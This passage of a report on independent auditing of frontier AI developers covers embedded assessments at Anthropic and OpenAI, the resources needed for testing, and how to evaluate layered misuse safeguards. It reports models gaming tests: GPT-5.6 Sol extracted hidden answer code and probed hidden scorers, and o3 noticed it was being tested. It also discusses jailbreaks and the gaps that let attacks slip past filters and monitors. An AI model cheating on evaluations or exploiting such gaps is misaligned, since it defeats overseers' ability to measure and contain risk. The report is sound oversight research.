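At AAL-1, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, an auditor can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system and relies heavily on what the company says and provides. AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. It also covers risks across the whole company, such as those from its internal use of AI, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. At AAL-3, the auditor makes even fewer assumptions and checks more of the relevant systems and processes itself. The auditor has to assume some good faith at every level below AAL-4, where it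 can rule out material deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues want frontier developers in general to start at AAL-1 and the leading ones to reach AAL-2 soon. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The methods still need research to make them workable and affordable, and developers and auditors have yet to try them together. The top level is so hard because, to rule out deception, an auditor would have to know that the model it tested was the one in use, that nobody had edited the logs, and that the company was not hiding another system. Some existing tools could prove such things without exposing secrets, such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about data without revealing the data. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think these tools must become more efficient on large computations before anyone can rely on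 them at scale.

### Designing an embedded assessment

The deepest access currently available to assessors comes from working inside the company. Charnock, Williams and colleagues define an embedded assessment as one that gives independent evaluators access comparable to that of employees who do similar risk work, or of senior alignment researchers. How much the evaluators can conclude depends on what they and the company agree in advance.

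The paper focuses on the AI agents that developers use internally. An assessor would ask whether monitoring covers what the agents do, recognises harmful behaviour and alerts a reviewer in time, and whether security controls would contain an agent if monitoring failed. It would also examine the models' alignment, including whether training rewards the wrong behaviour and whether current methods will still work on the models of the next three, six and twelve months. Some of this can be checked only during training. In OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent during one stage of training. If later training had taught the model not to write such thoughts down, an assessor who saw only the final version would have missed the change.

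The assessor would test systems directly, talk to staff, read internal documents, and check the findings from each against the others. Engineers often know things that nobody has written down, and they may tell an outsider about worries they have not raised with managers. But they may also censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels the assessor can't read.

An assessment of fixed length is easy to plan but may end just as the assessor finds something. A flexible one continues until the assessor has answered the agreed questions, although the assessor and the organization being assessed may disagree about when that is. With continuous access, the assessor can follow changes as they happen and check that fixes last, but may grow too close to the organization. Charnock and colleagues think AI is already progressing fast enough to warrant continuous assessment.

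Where that is not yet possible, someone has to decide when assessors visit. A developer that chooses the date may invite them when it expects good news, and one that knows the date has time to tidy up. The two sides can agree that certain events, such as a serious incident or a major rise in capabilities, will trigger a visit, but then the assessor usually depends on the developer to report them. Unannounced visits come closest to showing how the company normally works, but they are hard to arrange when visitors need vetting, supervision and company laptops. As a stopgap, the paper recommends regular reviews of flexible length, with extra ones after important events.

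The terms should let the assessor ask for more access as questions arise. Under the paper's proposal, the developer could refuse only by giving the assessor a specific reason. The developer would also promise not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope.

### The pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR ran the first embedded assessment at a frontier developer in March 2026. One of its staff, David Rein, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems the company uses to monitor and secure its internal agents. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave him substantial access and that Anthropic staff answered questions and offered feedback throughout. He found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic later fixed. In METR's view, none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the major claims in Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report for its Claude Opus 4.6 model.

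That result is narrow, because Rein worked alone, on a subset of the systems, in a one-off engagement. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, METR's account doesn't mention any check of whether people at Anthropic reviewed and acted on the behaviour that monitors flagged. The pilot showed that an outsider could find unknown weaknesses within weeks, but not how many remained. METR also compared Rein's findings with Anthropic's own claims, so its conclusion could not establish whether the monitoring was adequate for the risk.

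METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to a similar pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could use internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but always with an escort and on devices that stayed in the building. They also found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October. The summary described the monitoring system as it was three months earlier, and OpenAI had been expanding it even during the pilot.

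### From the September promises to the November agreements

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessment teams. Sam Altman pledged employee-like access at OpenAI the same day. Later that month Anthropic named Accenture, through its AI business Faculty, as an evaluator. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* quotes Anthropic as promising access "comparable to an employee's", with the details "still being worked out".

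Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, comes closest to the pledge. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, although the company can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Withholding the architecture could matter for safety, since Charnock, Williams and colleagues want assessors to measure how changes in architecture affect the monitoring of a model's reasoning.

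Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

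OpenAI's agreements of 16 November give each of its four assessors a separate task.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect this | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour, for a team of six over four months |
| METR | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Versions of the model saved during that run, with records of its training, tests and monitoring |
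| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, and safety documents, for six weeks |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to help correct unwanted behaviour | Internal models and systems, with Goodfire's own analysis tools |

Apollo will publish two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations, under terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz reports that Transluce cannot publish results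 about internal-only models. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed training run, and OpenAI has only provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

These terms limit what the assessors will be able to conclude. For example, Apollo will assess the claim that models have not attempted to subvert OpenAI's safeguards during internal use. But Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan evadir controles* (2026) reports that Apollo will examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, and will speak only to employees OpenAI selects. If Apollo finds no attempts, it will be able to report only that it recognised none in the material it saw.

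Mowshowitz welcomes the work and the choice of assessors, but says the access is "nothing like employee level". The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal chat, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. In October, METR had said that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

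### What developers fear, and what other industries do

Developers worry most about trade secrets. The information an assessor needs to judge a risk is often what a rival would most like to have, and an assessor on site may overhear or notice more than the agreement covers. Charnock, Williams and colleagues draw on banking for remedies. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, its team works in a lockable room with read-only access to the relevant systems. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. If a similar rule applied to joining competitors, an embedded assessor could pose less of a risk than the developer's own staff, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

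Security is partly a reason to bring assessors on site. Remote testing can expose passwords and other credentials over the internet, and someone who stole them might gain access to the model itself. On site, the developer can supply the devices, log what assessors do and keep material from leaving the building. US nuclear plants similarly escort all visitors through their protected areas. International nuclear inspectors are limited to agreed "strategic points", and the state they inspect can send someone with them. States must also consent to each inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets, which sets a precedent for OpenAI approving individual assessors.

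Legal risk is harder to remove. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could do the same with an assessor's findings. The assessor can agree to warn the developer of any such demand and to ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential. But as long as assessments are voluntary, a developer that invites scrutiny takes on a risk that its less open competitors avoid. Assessments also take up the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff. Developers can reduce this by using standard contracts and having one employee coordinate the visit.

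Most of these borrowed rules protect the company under inspection. Bank and nuclear regulators accept such rules too, but they are in a much stronger position because the law gives them the right to inspect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant, and the main regulator of national banks keeps examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to resident bank examination, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But METR is there because Anthropic invited it. If a developer refuses to show an embedded assessor something important, the assessor can object, disclose the refusal where its contract allows, or leave.

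## Judging whether the testing had enough resources

A model that has a dangerous capability can still score low on a test for it if the test is weak. For example, it may fail a virology test because it refused to answer, ran out of computing time or lacked a tool it needed. An assessor therefore has to look at how the testers got the score.

Appendix 3.1 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires tests to be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. A test is internally valid if its result is accurate for the setting where it was run. A virology test with only 20 questions would probably fail this requirement. A test is externally valid if its result is a fair guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. A multiple-choice test might not be if the hard part of making a pathogen is working out why an experiment failed. A test is reproducible if other people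 get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

### What the testers had to work with

Appendix 3.4 lists the resources that testers should have. An assessor can go through the list and ask for evidence of each one.

Each testing team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. As evidence, the Code suggests a relevant PhD or equivalent research experience, having designed a widely used test, or three years' work in the field. An assessor would ask who designed the test, who ran it and who read the model's failed attempts. Credentials are fairly weak evidence, since a good virologist may never have built software that lets a model use tools, and a good engineer may not notice that a failed protocol was one step from working. The team's record is more useful. If other testers later got much higher scores from a model the team had tested, the assessor should ask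 why.

Testers need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to its reasoning and internal numerical values. The assessor would ask which version they tested and how many of the model's failures on the tests were refusals.

The information testers need includes the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation), relevant training data and past test results. The assessor would ask for the developer's own best score on the same test. If the developer got 60 per cent and the outside testers got 35, the testers probably missed something. Training data matter because a model that has already seen the answers will score too high.

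**Time.** The Code's example of 20 business days is meant to cover designing or adapting a test, fixing its faults, running it and analysing the results. Outside testers had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, and single runs can be long. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the usual 3.3-hour limit on one software benchmark lets a model process about 7.3 million tokens. At that pace, a run of 50 million tokens would take about 23 hours. Testers who found a fault on the third day of a five-day test could fix it and repeat the runs perhaps once.

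The assessor would ask for a dated log showing when the testers first had working access, when they got their first valid result, whether the developer changed the model partway through, and when their findings were due. A scheduled twenty days of testing could include only ten usable ones. Developers can also give testers more time by letting them start on earlier versions of the model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that rates developers' safety practices, that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. The assessor would then need to know which version each result came from, and whether the testers repeated the important tests on the last version.

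The **computing budget** must allow for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. The assessor would ask for the limit on each run and the number of failed runs that reached it. If most failed runs reached the limit, the score may mainly reflect that limit.

A developer may rely on outside evaluators' assurances that they have enough staff. An assessor should ask for more, such as the number of person-days spent on each test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, published guidance titled *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The guidance acknowledges that outside evaluators will often be short of resources, but it leaves open whether versions of tests that use less computing count as good practice.

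Testing needs engineers to read the results and fix any software bugs or refusals that lower the score. The assessor would ask for a list of the faults the team found, with scores before and after each fix, and for the share of failed attempts that someone read. If a complicated test has no recorded faults, the most likely explanation is that nobody looked for them.

### Testing as hard as an attacker would try

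Even a well-funded team can get a misleadingly low score if its elicitation, the work of drawing out the most a model can do, is poor. Testers may write better prompts, add tools such as a command line, generate several answers and pick the best, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further. They may also build a harness, the software that lets a model work through a task in many steps. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, guidance from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), states that such techniques can improve performance by as much as training the model with 5 to 20 times more computing power.

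Appendix 3.2 of the Code adds two minimum conditions to the general requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation. Testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the developer's risk scenarios. They must also test the model under conditions that match its expected use, including the tools it will have. The second condition matters most for loss of control, where there may be no outside attacker and the relevant tools are the ones the developer gives its own agents.

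To apply the rule on misuse, an assessor needs to know which attackers the developer had in mind. AISI points out that attackers differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power available to them. A test that is adequate for a lone novice may be far too weak for an organised group. In connection with attacks on an organisation's security, the Code's glossary describes one such group as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. Over three months, ten people would put in about 600 person-days, compared with 80 for four testers working 20 business days. The testers may have advice from the developer and a version of the model without safeguards, but the assessor should ask whether that makes up for the difference.

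Even a well-matched test cannot cover everything attackers might try. METR (2024) warned that it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting and tools could achieve once a model is in wide use. It also warned that a developer could adjust a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping most of the underlying ability. This is harder to do when testers actively try to bring out that ability.

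Testers can also overdo elicitation. If they rewrite their prompts until a model passes a set of 30 tasks, the prompts may contain hints that no attacker would have. They can guard against this by developing their methods on one set of tasks and scoring the model on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that testers record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

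Testers can also easily give a model help that a real attacker would lack. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the runs they told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, repeated submissions raised scores by 25 percentage points with this feedback and 9 without it. The higher figure is a better guide to what a hacker could do, because a hacker can see whether an attempted break-in worked. Someone following a model's instructions for making a pathogen might wait weeks to find out whether a step was right, so the lower figure probably fits them better.

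### Checking whether the score has levelled off

An assessor who cannot tell in advance how much computing power a test needs can check how the score changed as the testers added more. If the score was still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends that reports describe such scores as lower bounds.

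AISI and the security company Irregular found in early 2026 that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than was typical for cybersecurity tests. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8 per cent of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so there was no obvious budget at which to stop.

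AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much the token budget can change an overall estimate of a model's capability. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. For the best models on AISI's shorter cyber tasks, the horizon at 80 per cent success was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is less reliable because the longest task in that suite takes only 12 hours. But the horizon clearly rose with the larger budget, and newer models gained more from extra computing than older ones. A budget that was large enough to test older models may therefore be too small for newer ones.

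McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, turned the check into a number. They compared the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

slope at the limit = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2

Dividing the gain from the last doubling by log₁₀ 2, which is about 0.30, gives the slope in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scored 40 per cent with 5 million tokens and 41 per cent with 10 million, the slope would be about 3.3 points. McFadyen and colleagues describe a slope below 1 point as weak remaining growth, equivalent to a gain of less than about 0.3 points from the last doubling.

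The researchers tested six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, with budgets well above the usual. The last column of the table shows each average gain divided by the increase in budget, so that the benchmarks can be compared.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
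| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

An assessor needs to see scores across the whole range of budgets, because the total gain from a larger budget doesn't show whether models were still improving at the limit. On TerminalBench, the gain was only 1.3 points, but the budget had risen by little more than a third and all six models were still improving at the limit. So were all ten models on AISI's suite of short cyber tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, much of the gain came well before the limit, so its size could overstate how much models were still improving there. Without feedback, five of the six models had levelled off by 5 million tokens.

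An assessor also needs to know how many runs the curve is based on. The short cyber suite had 71 tasks with five runs of each, or 355 runs per model. One success in the second half of the budget would add 0.28 percentage points, for a slope of 0.9, and two would give a slope of 1.9. Whether a model counts as still improving could therefore depend on a single run. An assessor should treat the cutoff used by McFadyen and colleagues as only a descriptive convention, as they do themselves.

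A curve can also level off because of how the test is set up. Limits on the number of steps, timeouts and poor handling of long tasks can all stop a model from using the tokens it has. Compaction, a common remedy, replaces the earlier part of the work with a summary so that the model does not run out of space in its context window. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on its simulated cyberattacks with a harness that used compaction. An assessor should therefore ask whether the testers tried better tools as well as more tokens, because if a new tool raises a score that had stopped rising, the model had not reached its limit.

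HealthBench appears to show the clearest plateau, since every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten separate attempts, the share of tasks with at least one passing answer rose from 50 to 78 per cent. An attacker who can recognise a good answer could therefore benefit from making more attempts even after longer runs stop helping.

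Testers cannot raise the budget forever, so they need a way to choose where to stop. Irregular suggests using the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when runs are too short to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget at which it is lowest is a sensible one for estimating what an attack would cost, but a richer attacker might spend much more.

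The length of the task is another rough guide to how many tokens a test should allow. In preliminary results from AISI, an agent uses thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute, millions on hour-long tasks, and billions on week-long tasks. If a developer worries about an attack that would take an expert a week, a model's failure at 10 million tokens is weak evidence that it cannot carry out the attack.

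### How many failures are enough

Suppose that the testers have a suitable budget and good tools, and the model fails a task in 20 independent runs out of 20. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the result leaves open at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A model that succeeds about 14 per cent of the time would fail every run of a 20-run test one time in 20. Ruling out a success rate of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes 299 runs without a success.

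Even a 1 per cent success rate per try may be too high if the attacker is persistent. With 50 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is roughly 40 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

| Runs, all failures | Highest success rate left open (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 50 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 78% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
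| 2,921 | 0.1% | 5% |

Testers would need almost 3,000 failed attempts in a row to be confident that an attacker with 50 tries had no more than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding.

Some tests are affordable to repeat hundreds or even thousands of times. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average cyber run cost around $10, so 299 runs of one task would cost about $3,000 and 2,921 runs about $29,000. Repeating all 71 tasks 299 times would cost more than $200,000, so testers would do better to spend the money on the few tasks that matter most to the verdict. Attackers pay the same prices, so if a $10 run succeeds 1 per cent of the time, a success costs them $1,000 on average. However, nobody can run 299 laboratory trials with human volunteers before a release.

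The calculation also assumes that the test works. If a file is missing or the scoring program rejects correct answers, 299 failures are no more informative than one. OpenAI says faults like these are common enough for evaluators to treat them as a standard risk. More runs also don't correct for poor elicitation or for a model that does badly on purpose because it recognises the test. An assessor should want evidence that success was possible, for example that a human expert or a stronger model had completed the task with the same tools.

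### When the test runs out

A test can also be too easy to be useful to an assessor. When the best models pass almost every task, testers cannot tell how much more those models could do. By mid-2026 this had happened to METR's main measure of what AI agents can do.

METR estimates a model's time horizon at 50 per cent success from a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software. Only five would take a skilled person 16 hours or more, so the suite gives little information about models that can do work of that length. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would score its work.

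The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

Counting runs where the model cheated as failures can make it look too weak, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives credit for a different skill, although finding a way around the rules is itself worrying in an agent. Leaving them out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR did not regard any of the three resulting figures as a robust measurement.

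Cheating affected METR's estimate more for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the earlier GPT-5.4. OpenAI recounts that the GPT-5.4 estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when reviewers removed the successes that came from cheating. The two figures differ by a factor of about two, compared with more than twenty for GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, and that it did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. METR based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which meant assuming that this model was not a large jump. The conclusion may well be right, but an assessor should not count METR's own test as strong support for it.

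AISI had a similar problem without the cheating. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest of its shorter cyber tasks, even with only 2.5 million tokens, so AISI could not tell how quickly their reliability would fall on longer ones. In a case like this, testers need harder tasks rather than more computing on the old ones. AISI did have one, a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model finished it with less than 30 million tokens.

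### What developers disclose about their testing

Many of these checks depend on details that developers have not always published. Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight companies' disclosures with Appendix 3.2. The disclosures included flexible token limits in cyber tests, and results over five attempts in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Those details help, but five attempts are too few to rule out a low success rate, because a model that failed all five could still have a true success rate as high as 45 per cent.

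OpenAI's May guidance asks for much more. It says a report on an outside evaluation should state the claim under test, the model version and safeguards, the harness and tools, and the number of steps, tokens and attempts. The report should also give the running time, the cost and, where possible, the expected cost per success. Evaluators should explain how they looked for cheating, refusals, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance, and how any confirmed cases changed the score. An assessor with this information could do most of the plateau check and the calculation of failures without going back to the testers.

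The guidance is less demanding than Appendix 3.4 of the Code about working conditions for outside evaluators. OpenAI says it advises evaluators on getting the most out of its models and shares reasoning traces where they need them, but it sets no minimum testing period. Its list of disclosures includes a test's running time but not the number of working days or the team's size and qualifications. A report could therefore include everything on the list without revealing, for example, that three people did the work in a week.

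OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least one baseline of its models through Codex, its own coding agent. This guards against a weak harness, and it suits the company to have outsiders test with the tool its customers use. But a harness that works well for ordinary programming may not be the best one for an attack, so an assessor would still ask what else the testers tried.

METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, published four weeks after the guidance, lists the model versions and documents that OpenAI supplied, explains the treatment of cheating and gives all three estimates. It does not state the token budget, the number of runs or how many days METR had. Developers could specify some of these amounts in advance. The example safety framework that METR (2025) offers developers has separate headings for qualified testing teams and adequate testing resources. If a developer gave numbers under these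 headings, an assessor could compare them with what the testers received.

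## Judging whether mitigations match the risk

Capability tests show how dangerous a model could be without mitigations. The assessor must then judge whether the developer's mitigations reduce that danger enough. Appendix 3.3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* ties the amount of testing to how much the developer relies on its safety mitigations when it accepts the risk. A developer may do little testing of its filter if it can show that its model isn't capable enough to help a weapon-maker. If it concedes that the model could help and relies on the filter to prevent this, it has to test the filter thoroughly, including under attack.

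The appendix lists factors for developers to consider but gives no procedure. AISI set out a procedure for misuse in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, and AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) summarises it in five steps. The procedure was written for developers, but an assessor can follow the same steps and ask for evidence at each one.

| Step in the judgement | AISI's method | Appendix 3.3 |
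|---|---|---|
| State the harm and the attacker | State the safeguard requirements | How far accepting the risk depends on the mitigations |
| List the mitigations | Establish a safeguards plan | Whether mitigations work as planned |
| Attack them | Document evidence of sufficiency | Whether anyone can circumvent or subvert them |
| Check where they run | No separate step | Whether anyone has deactivated them |
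| Estimate the residual risk | Decide whether the evidence is sufficient | Feeds the decision to accept the risk |
| Ask how long the result will hold | Plan regular reassessment | How likely their effectiveness is to change |

### The harm, the attacker and the list

AISI suggests deriving safeguard requirements from the developer's own policies. For example, if a policy bans users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model, the safeguards must prevent them from doing so. The developer should also state which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.

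An assessor may disagree with the developer at this first step. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), explains that Anthropic treats known biological and chemical weapons separately from novel ones. For known weapons, it focuses mainly on attackers with few resources, reasoning that well-resourced groups could make them anyway. Mowshowitz objects that making a task much easier matters even when some people can already do it. If he is right, Anthropic should also test its filters for known weapons against more skilled attackers.

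The assessment also depends on how the developer defines the harm. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" the relevant attackers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may help such attackers significantly, but says they do not meet the new threshold. An assessor who adopted the current policy's definition would not check whether the mitigations are adequate for the help the models may already give.

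A developer may also leave a harm off its list. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that offensive hacking is not one of the four threats in Anthropic's policy, although it led to more of the changes in Anthropic's report than anything else. The Code lists cyberattack as a specified risk, so an assessor working under the Code would have to add it.

The next step is to list the mitigations the developer relies on. AISI sorts them into system safeguards, which stop people who have access to the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it; access safeguards, which keep dangerous people away from the model; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two working over time. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed real-time classifiers (the filters), offline monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty programme for its more capable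 models.

For each mitigation, the assessor needs to know which products it covers, who is exempt, and what else has to happen for it to work. Offline monitoring examines conversations after they happen, so it can prevent harm only if someone acts on the findings. It also requires stored conversations. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because an attacker can divide harmful work into requests that each look innocent. The company has caught several attacks on its customers only by looking across many requests over time, which it could not do for a customer whose contract forbids storing any data.

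One model may need more than one assessment. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public with broader blocking filters and offers Mythos 5 by invitation. An assessor who found Fable 5's filters adequate would still have to assess Mythos 5 separately, and that verdict would depend much more on who is invited.

### Testing the mitigations under attack

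AISI accepts several kinds of evidence, including attacks by human testers, fixed sets of prompts and automated attacks. Fixed sets are easy to run and repeat, but they contain only attacks somebody has already thought of. Human testers can attack a single layer or the whole system. Assessors should want both kinds of attack, because they need to know how often each layer fails and whether the layers fail on the same requests.

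Measuring the harm that a mitigation is meant to prevent is sometimes more informative than measuring how often it blocks something. Anthropic wants to stop competitors from training their own models on its models' answers, since the resulting copies might have the abilities without the safeguards. Its defence shortens and paraphrases the reasoning that customers see. To test this, Anthropic trained other models on transcripts from its live service and measured how much they improved, which is more informative than counting how many answers the defence had altered. The defence clearly reduced the improvement in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic still describes the defence as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around it.

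The developer should also state how much effort its safeguards withstood. Anthropic concluded that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards on its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". An assessor should ask how many hours the testers spent, how skilled they were, what they knew about the defences, and how many accounts they lost. If a good tester needs 400 hours to break the safeguards, most novices will probably give up, but a funded group may not.

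AISI has tested deployed defences from outside, and in February 2026 it announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets many different harmful requests past the safeguards. Automation changes how much effort an attack takes, because an attacker with a working program needs computing time instead of expert time. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's August report that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources, which include its own testers and the bug bounty. He adds that AISI is probably nowhere near the limit of what attackers could find. So a developer's own testers failing to break a filter is fairly weak evidence that it works until more skilled testers have tried.

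In another outside test, METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. Anthropic wrote in August that none of the new weaknesses METR found were as severe as those the company already knew about. Mowshowitz first took this as good news, then changed his mind because it means that Anthropic was relying on monitoring with worse known weaknesses, and that a skilled outsider did not find the worst ones in three weeks.

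Assessors can roughly estimate how many weaknesses remain undiscovered by comparing the developer's list with an outsider's. Suppose the developer knows of 10 weaknesses and the outsider finds 6, of which 2 were already on the developer's list. The outsider found 2 of the 10 known weaknesses, so if the two searches were independent, the outsider probably finds about a fifth of all weaknesses. That would put the total at about 30, 16 of which neither side has found. The true number is likely to be higher, because both sides tend to find the easy ones. Assessors can make this estimate only if the developer writes down its list before the outsider starts.

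### Layers and coverage

Developers usually rely on several layers, so that one can catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail together. Suppose that two filters each miss 5 per cent of harmful requests:

share that gets through = miss rate of the first × miss rate of the second on what the first missed

If the failures are independent, the second filter also misses 5 per cent of what gets past the first, so 0.25 per cent gets through (0.05 × 0.05). If both filters fail on the same requests, the second catches nothing that the first missed, and the full 5 per cent gets through.

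If a developer trains two filters on the same examples, or builds them from the same language model, they are likely to miss many of the same harmful requests. Attackers also make the filters' failures less independent, because they keep using whatever gets past both. An assessor should therefore measure the combined miss rate directly, by running the requests that get past the first filter through the second and counting how many get past that too, rather than multiplying miss rates from separate tests.

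Both figures assume that every request passes through the filters. If 10 per cent of traffic bypasses them, and harmful requests are as common in that traffic as elsewhere, at least 10 per cent of harmful requests get through, however good the filters are.

| Traffic that bypasses both filters | Gets through if failures are independent | Gets through if both fail on the same requests |
|---|---|---|
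| None | 0.25% | 5% |
| 1% | 1.25% | 5.95% |
| 10% | 10.2% | 14.5% |

If the two safeguards fail independently and a tenth of traffic bypasses both, halving their miss rates would reduce the total miss rate only from 10.2 to 10.1 per cent. Closing nine-tenths of that gap instead would reduce it to 1.25 per cent. Attackers who know about the gap will all use it, so everything they send will get through.

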